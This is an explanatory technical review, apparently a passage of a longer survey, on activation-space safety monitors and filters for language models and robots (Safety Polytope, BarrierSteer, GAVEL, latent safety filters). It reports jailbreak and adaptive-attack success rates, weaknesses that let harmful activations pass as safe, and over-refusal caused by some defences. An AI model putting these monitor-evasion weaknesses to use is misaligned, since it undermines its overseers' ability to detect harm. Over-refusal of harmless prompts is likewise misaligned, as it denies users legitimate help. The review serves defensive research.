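A single half-space has to cover threats, fraud and self-harm with one set of weights. Chen and colleagues fit a polytope, which they call the Safety Polytope, with K flat sides, or facets. Each facet can respond to a different kind of harm.

Their argument for this shape comes from constrained decision processes, a standard model of an agent that earns rewards while keeping several kinds of cost under fixed budgets. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Suppose a list of features f describes each step, and the cost of kind j is a weighted sum φ_j·f. The expected total cost of a way of behaving π is then φ_j·F(π), where F(π) is the expected total of the features, with later steps discounted. The safety requirement becomes

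φ_j·F(π) ≤ ξ_j for every j

where ξ_j is the budget. Each line of this is a half-space, so together they form a polytope. Mixtures of safe behaviours are also safe. If the budget is 10 and two behaviours cost 4 and 8, choosing between them by coin toss costs 6 on average. Given demonstrations of several safe behaviours, one can therefore take the smallest polytope that contains them all and be sure that everything inside it is safe, without ever seeing a cost or an unsafe example.

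Chen and colleagues then use the model's activations as the features, citing evidence that language models represent many concepts as directions. This step is much less rigorous than the theory. The theory concerns averages over whole courses of behaviour, while the monitor judges the activation at one token. The theory's polytope is also fitted only to safe demonstrations and never extends beyond them. Computing it for N examples in 4,096 dimensions takes time that grows like N to the power 2,048, so Chen and colleagues instead train a classifier whose safe region is a polytope. That classifier also needs unsafe examples, and it can classify an unsafe activation as safe. The decision process makes a polytope a reasonable shape to try, but the theory's guarantee doesn't apply to the trained one.

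### The concept encoder, the loss and the projection

The trained layer that processes an activation before the facets is the concept encoder:

f(h) = max(0, E·h + e)

The encoder expands the 4,096 numbers of a Llama 2 or Ministral activation to 16,384, and a penalty pushes most of them to zero. This is meant to separate concepts that share neurons, so that a facet can depend on one concept at a time. The boundaries are flat in this expanded space but curved in the space of the original activations.

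Write v_k = φ_k·f(h) − ξ_k for the amount by which an activation violates facet k. A negative value means that the activation is on the safe side. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions φ_k and the thresholds ξ_k together to minimise

Σ_safe Σ_k max(0, κ + v_k) + Σ_unsafe max(0, κ − v_z) + penalties

where κ is a margin and z is the facet responsible for the unsafe example in question. A safe example must satisfy every facet by the margin, while an unsafe one only has to violate its own facet. Suppose K = 3 and κ = 1. A safe example with violations (−3, −0.4, −2) adds 0.6 to the loss, all of it from the middle facet, where it is too close to the boundary. An unsafe example with violations (−2, 0.3, −1) goes to the middle facet and adds 0.7.

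Initially, the facet responsible for an example is the one it violates most. This rule alone could assign nearly all the examples to a few facets, so the training procedure randomly reassigns some to other facets they already violate, until the spread across facets reaches a target.

Chen and colleagues replace an activation h outside the polytope with the h′ that solves this problem:

minimise ‖h′ − h‖₁ subject to v_k(h′) ≤ 0 for all k

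The distance ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes to the individual numbers. In practice, the method takes 100 gradient steps on a loss that penalises both distance and constraint violations, so h′ can end up slightly outside the polytope.

### How well the polytope works

Chen and colleagues tested three models against nine attack methods, eight from HarmBench and one adaptive attack. For each model, they trained the defence on the three HarmBench methods that had worked best against that model, using 80% of the attack prompts, and tested it on all nine methods. They measured the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%.

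| Model | Attack success, undefended | With the polytope | MMLU, undefended | With the polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

The Qwen2 average obscures the difference between the adaptive attack, which succeeded every time with or without the defence, and the other eight attacks, which succeeded less than 1% of the time on average.

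The unchanged MMLU scores are also weak evidence that the polytope rarely flags harmless inputs. Chen and colleagues also tested the same polytope with the model set to output "Sorry" whenever an activation fell outside it. Ministral's MMLU score dropped to 28.5%, barely above guessing. The polytope must have flagged a large share of ordinary exam questions, and the projection happened to leave the answers intact. A monitor that blocked or escalated those cases would have been unusable on Ministral. On the other two models, refusing lowered the score by only one or two points.

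Ministral's answers also became incoherent more often than the other models' when the defence acted on an attack. Incoherent answers count as successful defences because they are not harmful.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a plain neural network of about the same size on the same labels and used it both to classify activations and to steer them. The attack figures below are averages over all nine methods.

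| Model | Accuracy, polytope | Accuracy, plain network | Attack success, polytope | Attack success, plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 91.2% | 97.3% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 90.8% | 92.9% | 3.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% | 11.8% | 16.4% |

The plain network detected unsafe activations better than the polytope on every model, but it was worse for steering. On Ministral, steering with it made three of the nine attacks more successful than they were with no defence. A network with five extra layers detected about as well as the polytope and also steered worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good geometric model of the activations matters more for defence than classification accuracy does. But a monitor that only raises alarms never has to steer activations back into the safe region, so the plain network would be the better choice for it.

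Later work supports this reading. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that a single probe and a polytope with 16 facets distinguished harmful from benign activations about equally well. On Mistral 7B, projection into the polytope gave a worse balance of safety and general ability than fine-tuning the model against probes.

Uehara and colleagues found that many facets were redundant. As they added facets for some categories, each unsafe example violated more of them, but accuracy didn't improve. They also tried replacing the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few active features. With this change, two facets were best for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5 9B. Replacing the flat facets with cones raised overall accuracy from 94.0% to 95.6%. All of these tests used the same kind of data as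 the training set.

Their most discouraging result comes from a moderation test with 482 prompts. Qwen2 1.5B alone blocked 82.4% of the harmful prompts and allowed 96.5% of the helpful ones. Adding a polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked by only 1.7 points, to 84.1%, and lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed by 7.2 points, to 89.3%.

### What the facets came to represent

Training used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", not the BeaverTails categories. Chen and colleagues then measured how much each facet's violations revealed about each category. Without the concept encoder, a typical facet responded to many kinds of harm, and one facet was strongly associated with eight categories. With the encoder, strong associations more often linked a facet to only one category.

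Researchers masked words in sentences about child abuse and measured how much a facet's response changed, to see what it reacted to. One facet was most sensitive to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying, with a weaker response to violence. On sentences about terrorism, some facets reacted to one concept and others to several.

These meanings emerged during training, and people named them afterwards, so an engineer can't assume that a "kidnapping" facet covers all kidnapping or that one will appear again after retraining. Chen and colleagues also scaled the associations so that the best facet in each category always scores 1. A score of 1 therefore identifies the best-fitting facet but doesn't measure how well it fits.

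The encoder improved the defence on two models. On Ministral, it reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 51.5% to 1.7%. Qwen2, whose activations have only 1,536 dimensions, was well defended without the encoder.

### BarrierSteer: a learned barrier with a control rule

BarrierSteer borrows a tool from robotics called a control barrier function. An engineer writes down a function b(h) of the machine's state h that is zero or positive wherever the machine is safe, such as the distance to a wall minus a safety margin. The controller may then choose only movements that satisfy

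db/dt ≥ −α·b(h)

with α > 0. Far from the boundary, b is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary b = 0, and it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays there. If the machine is already outside, b is negative and has to rise, which shrinks the violation exponentially. A larger α permits a faster approach from inside and demands a faster return from outside.

Robot builders often know such limits beforehand. Nobody can write down b for harmful text, so Tran and colleagues learn it. They train four barriers per model, each a five-layer network that turns an activation into one number, with the loss

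Σ_safe Σ_k max(0, −b_k(h)) + λ Σ_unsafe max(0, min_k b_k(h) + ε)

Safe activations must satisfy all the barriers, and unsafe ones must violate at least one by a margin ε. The logic is the same as for the polytope, but the boundaries can curve.

For the correction, Tran and colleagues treat the change from one token to the next as a velocity, v = h_t − h_{t−1}. They look for the closest velocity u that satisfies the barrier condition:

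minimise ‖u − v‖² subject to ∇b(h_t)·u + α·b(h_t) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b points in the direction in which b rises fastest. With a single barrier the solution is a formula, so no search is necessary:

u = v + [max(0, −(∇b·v + α·b)) / ‖∇b‖²]·∇b

The model continues from the corrected activation, h_{t−1} + u. Suppose b(h) = 3 − h₁, so that an activation is safe when its first number is at most 3. The previous activation was (2, 0), the current one is (4, 1) and α = 0.1. Then v = (2, 1), b = −1 and ∇b = (−1, 0). The formula gives u = (−0.1, 1), so the corrected activation is (1.9, 1). The correction cancels the movement towards the boundary, moves the first number 0.1 away from it and leaves the second number at 1.

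BarrierSteer's formula is much faster to compute than the polytope's 100 gradient steps. On Qwen2, a correction took 2.4 milliseconds per token with BarrierSteer and 191 with the polytope. Generating answers to one set of harmful requests took 35 seconds without a defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with the polytope.

### Merging several barriers

To keep the formula when there are several barriers, Tran and colleagues merge them into one:

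B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ_k e^(−κ·b_k(h))

κ sets how closely B follows the smallest b_k (it is unrelated to the polytope's margin). B is never larger than the smallest b_k, so B ≥ 0 implies that every barrier is satisfied. If b₁ = 0.5, b₂ = 2 and κ = 1, then B ≈ 0.30, which is slightly stricter than the true minimum of 0.5. With κ = 10, B ≈ 0.50.

Because barriers can be merged, a developer can add one for a new kind of harm without retraining the others. Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 risk categories and applied them to Qwen2, which gave harmful answers to 22.8% of test prompts without them. A single barrier, trained on only one category, reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.86%. Merged linear probes, which have flat boundaries, still reduced it to 2.9%, achieving most of the networks' improvement.

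The experiment used κ = 0.01, which makes the merged barrier extremely strict. If all 14 barriers have the same value b, then B = b − ln(14)/0.01, or about b − 264. Unless the separate barriers have values in the hundreds, B is far below zero almost everywhere, which counts as a severe violation, and the correction becomes very strong once any one barrier triggers it. Tran and colleagues measured only harmful answers, so the effect on ordinary answers is unknown.

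### Results across four models and ten attacks

Tran and colleagues' main experiment was stricter than Chen and colleagues' in one important respect. They trained on 320 harmful behaviours and tested on 80 others, so the defence had to handle new kinds of request as well as new wordings. The training data included nine attack methods. A tenth method, an adaptive attack that optimises against the defended model, appeared only in the test.

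| Model | Nine attacks: undefended | Polytope | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: undefended | Polytope | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

BarrierSteer did better than the polytope on every model and against both kinds of attack. The polytope did far worse than in Chen and colleagues' own tests, where attack success on Ministral was 3.25%. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the new behaviours. If they are right, the earlier results depended heavily on overlap between training and test requests. The steering weights may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues tuned them separately for each model, while Tran and colleagues used the same weights for every model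 and tried other values only on Gemma, where the change made little difference.

The strength α also varied between models. The paper gives α = 0.01 for the main results, but the numbers for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match its runs at α = 0.1. No single value works well for every model. At 0.01, the adaptive attack still succeeded 61% of the time on Ministral. At 0.1, Qwen2 refused 60% of harmless prompts in an over-refusal test, compared with 28% without the defence.

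The models mostly kept their general ability, but Qwen2's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. The polytope did the same damage. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, barely changed with either defence, so such a test can evidently miss harm to longer chains of reasoning.

The gains depend on the choice of correction as well as on detection. In another test on Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the barriers only for detection and applied a fixed correction whenever a barrier was triggered. Attack success fell from 19.5% to 18.2% with one fixed correction and to 12.5% with another, but it fell to zero when the barrier's gradient determined the correction.

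### What the guarantee covers

Tran and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their correction keeps an activation inside the merged region if it starts there, and otherwise reduces the violation to at most e^(−α) times its previous size. The published algorithm leaves activations that satisfy all the barriers unchanged, so only the second guarantee matters in practice. That guarantee is weak at the strengths used, requiring the violation to shrink by only about 1% per step with α = 0.01 and about 10% with α = 0.1. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a single correction may not bring the activation back inside. The large reductions in attack success were found experimentally and don't follow from the theorem.

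The proof also assumes that the activation moves smoothly and that the controller sets its velocity directly. These assumptions fit a robot arm better than a language model. A language model picks a word from a fixed vocabulary at each step, and the activation can jump a long way when the word changes. The controller also has little influence on the next activation. BarrierSteer edits the output of layer 20, but the first 20 layers compute the next token's activation without using that edit, so the edit can affect that activation only by changing which word the model picks. Tran and colleagues call their assumption a local approximation for a single step and check the barriers again at every token. This is a reasonable way to choose a correction, but it doesn't prove that a whole answer will stay inside the region.

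Even perfect control would guarantee only that b(h) ≥ 0. The text could still be harmful if b does not capture the intended property, and b is learned from a finite set of answers that a fallible classifier labelled. The barriers may not exclude a kind of harm that is missing from the training data. Later layers can also produce harmful text from an activation that the barriers accept.

On Gemma, BarrierSteer stopped all nine familiar attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time, with wide variation between runs. Making the correction ten times stronger did not lower the success rate, which was then 67%. A stronger correction should have lowered it if weak steering were the problem, so the learned barriers are more likely at fault. They probably classify some activations that lead to harmful answers as safe.

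## How can a region be set in advance, and how much of it is still learned?

Nobody can tell what a region fitted to labels means from its weights, so an engineer who wants a readable boundary has to specify it in advance. The boundary can be a forbidden combination of concepts, a limit in metres or degrees, or a proven property of the network. Alternatively, the engineer can pick a region of activation space and train the network to map normal inputs to it.

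However, a rule about threats or metres contains no neuron values, so it has to be connected to the activations, and in practice that connection comes from training.

### Rules over concept detectors

GAVEL, which Rozenfeld and colleagues published in January 2026, applies written rules to language models. The rules use 23 named "cognitive elements", which are things a model may be doing or discussing at a given token. Seven are directives to the user, such as to click a link or send money. Three are tasks, such as creating content, six are behaviours, such as making threats or posing as a human, and seven are topics, such as taxation. A token can have several elements or none.

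GPT-4.1 wrote the training text for the concept detectors, about 300 short examples per element, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats. When Rozenfeld and colleagues ran these sentences through the model, the activations reflected the intended element only weakly. They therefore told the model to think about the element, by name, while revising the sentence, and recorded the activations as it wrote the revision. This made the detectors more accurate, but their training activations came from a model told to think about one concept, which is not how the elements arise in real conversations.

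For each token, the monitor collects the attention outputs from layers 13 to 26 of Mistral 7B. Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running memory, processes these outputs five tokens at a time and produces 23 separate probabilities. Each training example targeted only one element, but the network also detected combinations. In 54% of the harmful dialogues it detected, some tokens carried several elements at once.

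An element counts as present if its probability passes a threshold anywhere within a window of tokens, which in the tests was usually the whole conversation. A rule is then a formula over these yes-or-no values. The phishing rule is

create content AND (click OR provide something OR personal information)

and the rule for tax scams is just threats AND taxation. The romance scam rule requires emotional engagement, either trust-building or posing as a human, and at least one of eight further elements (the seven directives and payment tools). The framework also allows NOT, but none of the nine rules in the main tests uses it.

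In terms of sets, let A, B and C be the activations on which three detectors fire. A rule that forbids A AND (B OR C) leaves the safe region

R = Aᶜ ∪ (Bᶜ ∩ Cᶜ)

where ᶜ means "outside". The engineer decides how the three pieces fit together, and the training data determine where each piece lies.

For operators who want an adjustable alarm, GAVEL also computes a score for a rule with k required elements, the geometric mean of their probabilities:

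S = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_k)^(1/k)

Two elements at 0.9 give a score of 0.9, while one at 0.99 and one at 0.01 give about 0.1, so strong evidence for one element can't make up for the absence of another.

GAVEL follows the example of computer security, where defenders share rule sets for tools such as Snort, which inspects network traffic, and YARA, which searches files for patterns. GAVEL's rules and example sentences are plain text, so people could share them in the same way, and each model owner would train detectors from them.

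In computer security, anomaly-based detection learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, much like a benign-fitted region. Specification-based detection starts from a written description of what a program may do and flags everything else. Rules for Snort and YARA mostly describe known attacks instead, and let through whatever matches none of them. GAVEL's rules work the same way, so its safe region includes every harm for which nobody has written a rule.

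### How well the rules worked

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, from phishing to racist content. For each kind, they used 100 harmful conversations and 500 benign ones on closely related subjects, such as questions about the history of an ethnic group. They set aside another 50 harmful conversations per kind for choosing thresholds. GPT-4.1 generated both the test conversations and the training sentences, which probably made the task easier.

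The most informative comparison is with a classifier that used the same type of activation but learned each kind of misuse directly from 1,000 harmful dialogues. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the true positive rate and the share of benign cases that raise no alarm. UltraChat and DialogSum are collections of ordinary conversations.

| Monitor on Mistral 7B | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positives, related benign subjects | False positives, UltraChat | False positives, DialogSum |
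|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules over concept detectors | 0.99 | 0.96 | under 1% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Classifier for each misuse | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% | 3% | 0% |

The rules handled near misses much better than the direct classifier, which flagged 35% of the benign conversations related to phishing. The phishing rule flagged almost none of them. On UltraChat, however, the rules raised about three times as many false alarms as the classifier. This may be partly because nine rules run at once. Nine independent rules that each fire on 1% of benign conversations would together raise an alarm on 8.6% of them. Rozenfeld and colleagues emphasise the near-zero rate on related subjects, but most chatbot traffic resembles UltraChat more than it resembles near misses.

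The near-zero rates are also the best in the paper. Three of its comparisons give false positive rates of 0%, 4% and 14% for online shopping scams, and 0%, 2% and 9% for racist content.

GAVEL caught between 86% (tax scams) and 100% (romance scams and anti-LGBTQ content) of cases, and GPT-4 did about as well by reading the text. GAVEL did much better than GPT-4 on a subtler task, in which a model promoted a medical service while appearing to give neutral advice. A rule combining healthcare, either deception or promotion, and either trust-building or role-playing caught 73% of these conversations with 1% false positives, while GPT-4 caught 24% with no false positives.

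The same sentences and rules also worked on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, although smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier activations. The text can be reused, but each model needs newly trained detectors. The English sentences were also enough for conversations in Spanish and Mandarin, where the rules caught 86% to 98% of cases across four kinds of misuse, with at most 2% false positives.

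Results varied more for an automated tool that wrote its own elements and rules from a description of the harm. It caught 97% of examples of political risk and over 90% of hate speech in public test collections, but only 76% of phishing guidance. These true positive rates don't account for false alarms, so a rule that fired on everything would score 100%. Running the monitor adds only 0.21 milliseconds to the roughly 32 milliseconds each token already takes.

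### Specification error and detection error

A rule-based monitor can miss a harm because the rule does not cover it (a specification error) or because a detector misses one of the rule's elements (a detection error). False alarms have the same two sources. If a rule covers 90% of harmful conversations and the monitor fires on 95% of those, it catches 85.5% of all harmful conversations. Perfect detectors would raise that only to 90%.

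The phishing rule contains a specification error that is visible from reading it. Rozenfeld and colleagues give the rule in two forms that don't match. The readable form refers to directives to click, grant something or give personal information. The formula replaces "grant" with "provide" and treats personal information as a topic instead of a directive. An email that asks someone to approve remote access to a computer satisfies the readable form but may not satisfy the formula. A letter to a doctor about one's own medical history satisfies the formula, because the model is creating content that contains sensitive personal data. Editing one line of the rule would fix both problems, which better detectors would not do.

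The long window causes another kind of specification error because the rule does not require its elements to belong to the same piece of text. If a user asks for a birthday poem and later for help with a phone, the model might tell them to click on the settings menu. The phishing rule then fires because the window contains both content creation and a directive to click.

The rule against election propaganda is broader still, as it forbids any combination of creating content and electoral politics. Read literally, it covers a neutral summary of a party's programme. When GPT-4 judged the conversations using the definitions behind the rules, it flagged 30% of the benign election conversations, and without the definitions it flagged none. GAVEL flagged 1%. If the rule is as broad as it looks, accurate detectors should have fired on many of these conversations. The thresholds may explain the difference,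 since Rozenfeld and colleagues set them partly on held-out examples of the misuse. If so, fitting the thresholds hid a flaw in the written rule by making the boundary narrower in practice.

A rule's error rates depend on how it combines its detectors. An example is the rule A AND (B OR C), with three independent detectors that each have a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%.

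| Elements in the text | Should the rule fire? | Chance that it fires |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Yes | 0.95 × (1 − 0.05²) ≈ 94.8% |
| A and B | Yes | 0.95 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 90.5% |
| A only | No | 0.95 × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 9.3% |
| None | No | 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.5% |

False alarms are rare on unrelated text when a rule requires two things at once, because two detectors have to fail together. On benign text that contains A, one false alarm from B or C is enough to trigger the rule, so the false alarm rate is nearly twice that of one detector. Each additional alternative inside the brackets raises the rate. With eight alternatives, as in the romance rule, detectors of this quality would wrongly satisfy the bracket in about 34% of texts that contain none of the eight.

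Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because in GAVEL one network computes all 23 probabilities from the same vectors, and it learned from sentences written by one language model. If the three detectors always gave false alarms together, text with none of the elements would trigger the rule 5% of the time, ten times the rate in the table. If B and C always missed together, the rule would catch 90.3% of texts with all three elements instead of 94.8%. Correlation can also help, since if the false alarms of B and C always coincided, the rule's false alarm rate on text with only A would fall from 9.3% to 4.8%.

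The most damaging error occurs when a detector confuses one element with another. Suppose B and C each fire falsely on 30% of texts that contain A, but rarely on other texts. The rule then fires on 48% of texts that contain only A. Multiplying the detectors' separate error rates would hide this, so an operator has to measure the whole rule on benign text that resembles the harmful text.

Long conversations raise the error rates further. Suppose a detector gives a false alarm on one in 1,000 five-token segments. A conversation of 2,000 tokens has 400 segments. If the errors are independent, the detector wrongly marks its element as present in about a third of such conversations.

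### Limits in physical units

Physical limits are easier to check than limits on a concept such as "threat". People disagree about what counts as a threat, but an engineer can measure a distance and work out how far off a detector's reading is. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements for vehicles and robots concern objects, positions and times instead of pixels or neurons, and that errors in perception carry over into any symbolic description of the scene.

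Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, built a monitor for such limits. A network turns small overhead images into an activation of 128 numbers, and a further layer predicts seven physical quantities from it, such as the clearance to pedestrians. Each limit has a margin, which is positive when the limit holds. For a minimum clearance of one metre at every one of the last five time steps, the margin is

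ρ = min over the last five steps of (d_t − 1)

If the clearances were 3.0, 2.4, 1.9, 1.7 and 1.6 metres, then ρ = 0.6. When a rule joins two conditions with AND, the monitor takes the smaller of their margins, and with OR it takes the larger. If a condition only has to hold at some point in the last five steps, the monitor takes the maximum over time instead of the minimum.

The monitor has access only to predicted margins, so Hoxha and colleagues measure how much the network overestimates margins in episodes where they know the true positions. They choose an allowance q large enough to cover 90% of these errors, subtract it from each predicted margin, and certify the step as safe only if the result is not negative. With q = 0.4, the predicted margin of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and the step passes. With q = 1.0, it becomes −0.4 and the monitor marks the step as uncertain.

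This design lets an operator change the rule without retraining the network. If every predicted quantity is off by at most 0.4, any combination of minimums and maximums of those quantities is also off by at most 0.4. The operator can therefore write a new combination and compute its error allowance from errors already recorded.

The error allowance still depends on how the network represents time. One version predicts the seven current values and stores them, so a rule about a long period has to allow for the worst error at any step. Another directly predicts the minimum and maximum of each quantity over five set periods, 70 numbers in all. For a rule about the front margin over 17 steps at a simulated crossing, the allowance was 2.25 in the first version and 0.56 in the second. Over two steps, the first version had the smaller allowance, 0.21 against 0.33.

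On real driving data from Waymo, both versions met the guaranteed 90%. But one limit held at 96% of time steps, and the second version certified 32% of the steps that violated it. The guarantee covers errors averaged over all steps, and violations were so rare that missing about a third of them barely affected the average. For another limit, which held at 62% of steps, the monitor was overly conservative and certified only about half of the safe steps. Both limits were exact, so all of these errors came from the learned predictions.

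The sensors can also lack the necessary information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a test in which a robot arm handled a pan of wax on a hotplate, with a temperature limit of 72 °C. One monitor used activations computed from a colour camera alone, and another also had an infrared camera. Over 20 trials, the robot always lifted the pan in time with the infrared camera, but failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials without it.

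A standard accuracy test would have done little to reveal this. A linear probe on the colour-camera activations classified the wax as safe or overheated with 87% accuracy. But most examples were safe, and the probe's balanced accuracy was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. With infrared added, balanced accuracy was 99%.

### Latent safety filters

A limit on the present state may come too late. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. At 6 metres from a wall it has hit nothing, but it can no longer avoid the wall. Control engineers therefore distinguish the failure set, where the harm has already happened, from the larger unsafe set, from which no action can prevent it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the unsafe set from the failure set:

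V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a))}

Here s is the state, ℓ(s) is the margin to failure, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the machine will ever reach from s if it always takes the best available action. The unsafe set is where V is negative.

In the classical method, an engineer writes both ℓ and f by hand. Some failures, such as sweets spilling out of a bag, have no known formula, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learned both functions in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Their latent safety filter replaces the state with an activation z of a world model, a network that predicts how its own activations will change after an action. A classifier trained on images labelled as failures supplies ℓ, the world model supplies f, and reinforcement learning finds an approximate V. If the task controller's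 next action would bring V below a small threshold, the filter switches to the action that keeps V highest. Only the equation and this switching rule are set in advance, much as BarrierSteer takes a control rule from robotics and learns the constraint.

The learned version can come close to the exact one. In a simulated car problem with a known correct answer, the filter misclassified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. In a simulated task with blocks that might topple, V turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier fired at step 28, when they had fallen. The filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%.

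The filter is limited by the training data. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the car's data, the filter treated every state that required a right turn as unsafe. They acknowledge that even a perfect solution would offer assurance only within the robot's representation of the world.

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user choose the failure set while the robot is running. The user supplies an image of the outcome to avoid, such as objects in one area of a table, and the world model turns it into an activation z_c. The failure set is

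{z : cos(P(z), P(z_c)) ≥ t}

where P is an extra layer that makes similar failures point in similar directions. Raw activations gave poor measures of similarity, so Agrawal and colleagues trained P and chose t using pairs of examples labelled as similar. The user therefore picks the centre of the forbidden region, while data determine its size and what counts as near.

All these filters depend on what the encoder, the part of the network that turns images into activations, preserves. If a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same activation, a filter has to treat them alike. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured the effect of this with a ball in a simulated maze. A block sat at a random place, visible only in the camera images, and an action was a hazard if it would make the ball touch the block or a wall.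 They prepared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. They built three filters and set each threshold to accept about 2% of hazards.

| Source of the activations | Pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 0% | 30% | 39% |
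| World model trained with safety labels added | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 16% | 72% |

The planner without a filter also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all its runs ended in a collision. The ordinary world model received images that showed the block, but its activations hardly reflected it. That model's filter still accepted only about 2% of all hazards, because walls caused most of them, but it accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block.

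To explain the refusals, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar activations and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell can exclude a hazard only by refusing every safe action in the same cell. They prove that, to accept no hazard in the data, such a filter must refuse at least the share of safe actions that fall in cells also containing a hazard. That share was 94% to 97% for the two world models and 44% to 46% for the separate encoder. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the filters in the table refused less. The rule against touching anything was the same in all three cases, but the encoder determined whether the filter was usable or usually stopped the ball short of its goal.

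Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, constructed a system whose activations always indicate safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily dangerous. No monitor that reads only those activations can detect the danger.

Errors in the predicted dynamics cause a different problem, because they can go undetected. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, sent a simulated car into a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. One of the filters they compared, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), counts an activation as unsafe when several predictors disagree about it. The predictors agreed on a wrong forecast, and the car crashed.

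Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the predicted activation ẑ with the one computed from the next image. It uses the recent errors to set a radius q and then takes the worst value nearby:

V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

The safe region shrinks when the predictions are poor and expands again when they improve. The simulated car avoided the obstacle. In tests where a real robot arm received delayed camera images, this filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing one. But V is still learned, and the filter can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong.

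### Regions fixed by training

The order of work can also be reversed, with the region first and the activations second. Deep SVDD, an anomaly detection method from 2018, fixes a point c in activation space and trains a network φ to place normal examples close to it:

minimise (1/n) Σ_i ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² + λ‖w‖²

where w stands for the network's weights. The safe region is a ball, {h : ‖h − c‖ ≤ r}. Its shape and centre are settled before training begins, and the hope is that abnormal inputs, which had no part in the training, will land farther away.

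Very little of this region is a priori in a useful sense. The centre c is usually the untrained network's average output on the training data, and the radius r comes from the distances of normal examples from c. Nearly any other centre would work equally well, because all the information about what is normal ends up in the network's weights.

With a preset centre c, training can also easily produce a network that outputs c for every input, which fits perfectly but never raises an alarm. The standard precaution is to keep c away from zero and omit the constant terms from each layer, because those terms make such an output easy to learn. Even then, the objective doesn't require dangerous inputs to land outside the ball. The method also needs a network trained for the purpose, so applying it to an existing language model would mean altering the model or adding a new network on top of its activations.

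### What a fitted region takes from its designer

Fitted regions also depend on decisions made in advance, which can matter as much as the data. With the type of internal vector that Rozenfeld and colleagues rejected, the same rules had a false positive rate of 20% instead of 1% on ordinary benign conversations and caught 31% of racist content instead of 100%.

The designer also chooses the region's shape, and more data can't change that choice. A box doesn't capture how neurons vary together, however many recordings it is fitted to, and a minimum value along the Assistant Axis doesn't detect changes at right angles to the axis.

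## Can a fitted region carry a proven guarantee?

A box fitted to recorded activations also contains many activations that nobody recorded, and fitting alone doesn't establish how the network treats those. For some networks, an engineer can prove it. Split the network at the monitored layer into a first part f, which turns an input x into an activation, and a second part g, which turns the activation into the output. For a box B, the argument runs as follows:

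1. For every activation v in B, the output g(v) has the required property. (An engineer proves this once, before deployment.)
2. The activation f(x) of the current input lies in B. (The monitor checks this for every input.)
3. Therefore the output for x has the required property.

This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes the standard form, in which one proves that a component has a property whenever an assumption holds, and then proves that the rest of the system makes the assumption true. Here a runtime check replaces the second proof, so nobody has to prove anything about f, which may contain most of the network.

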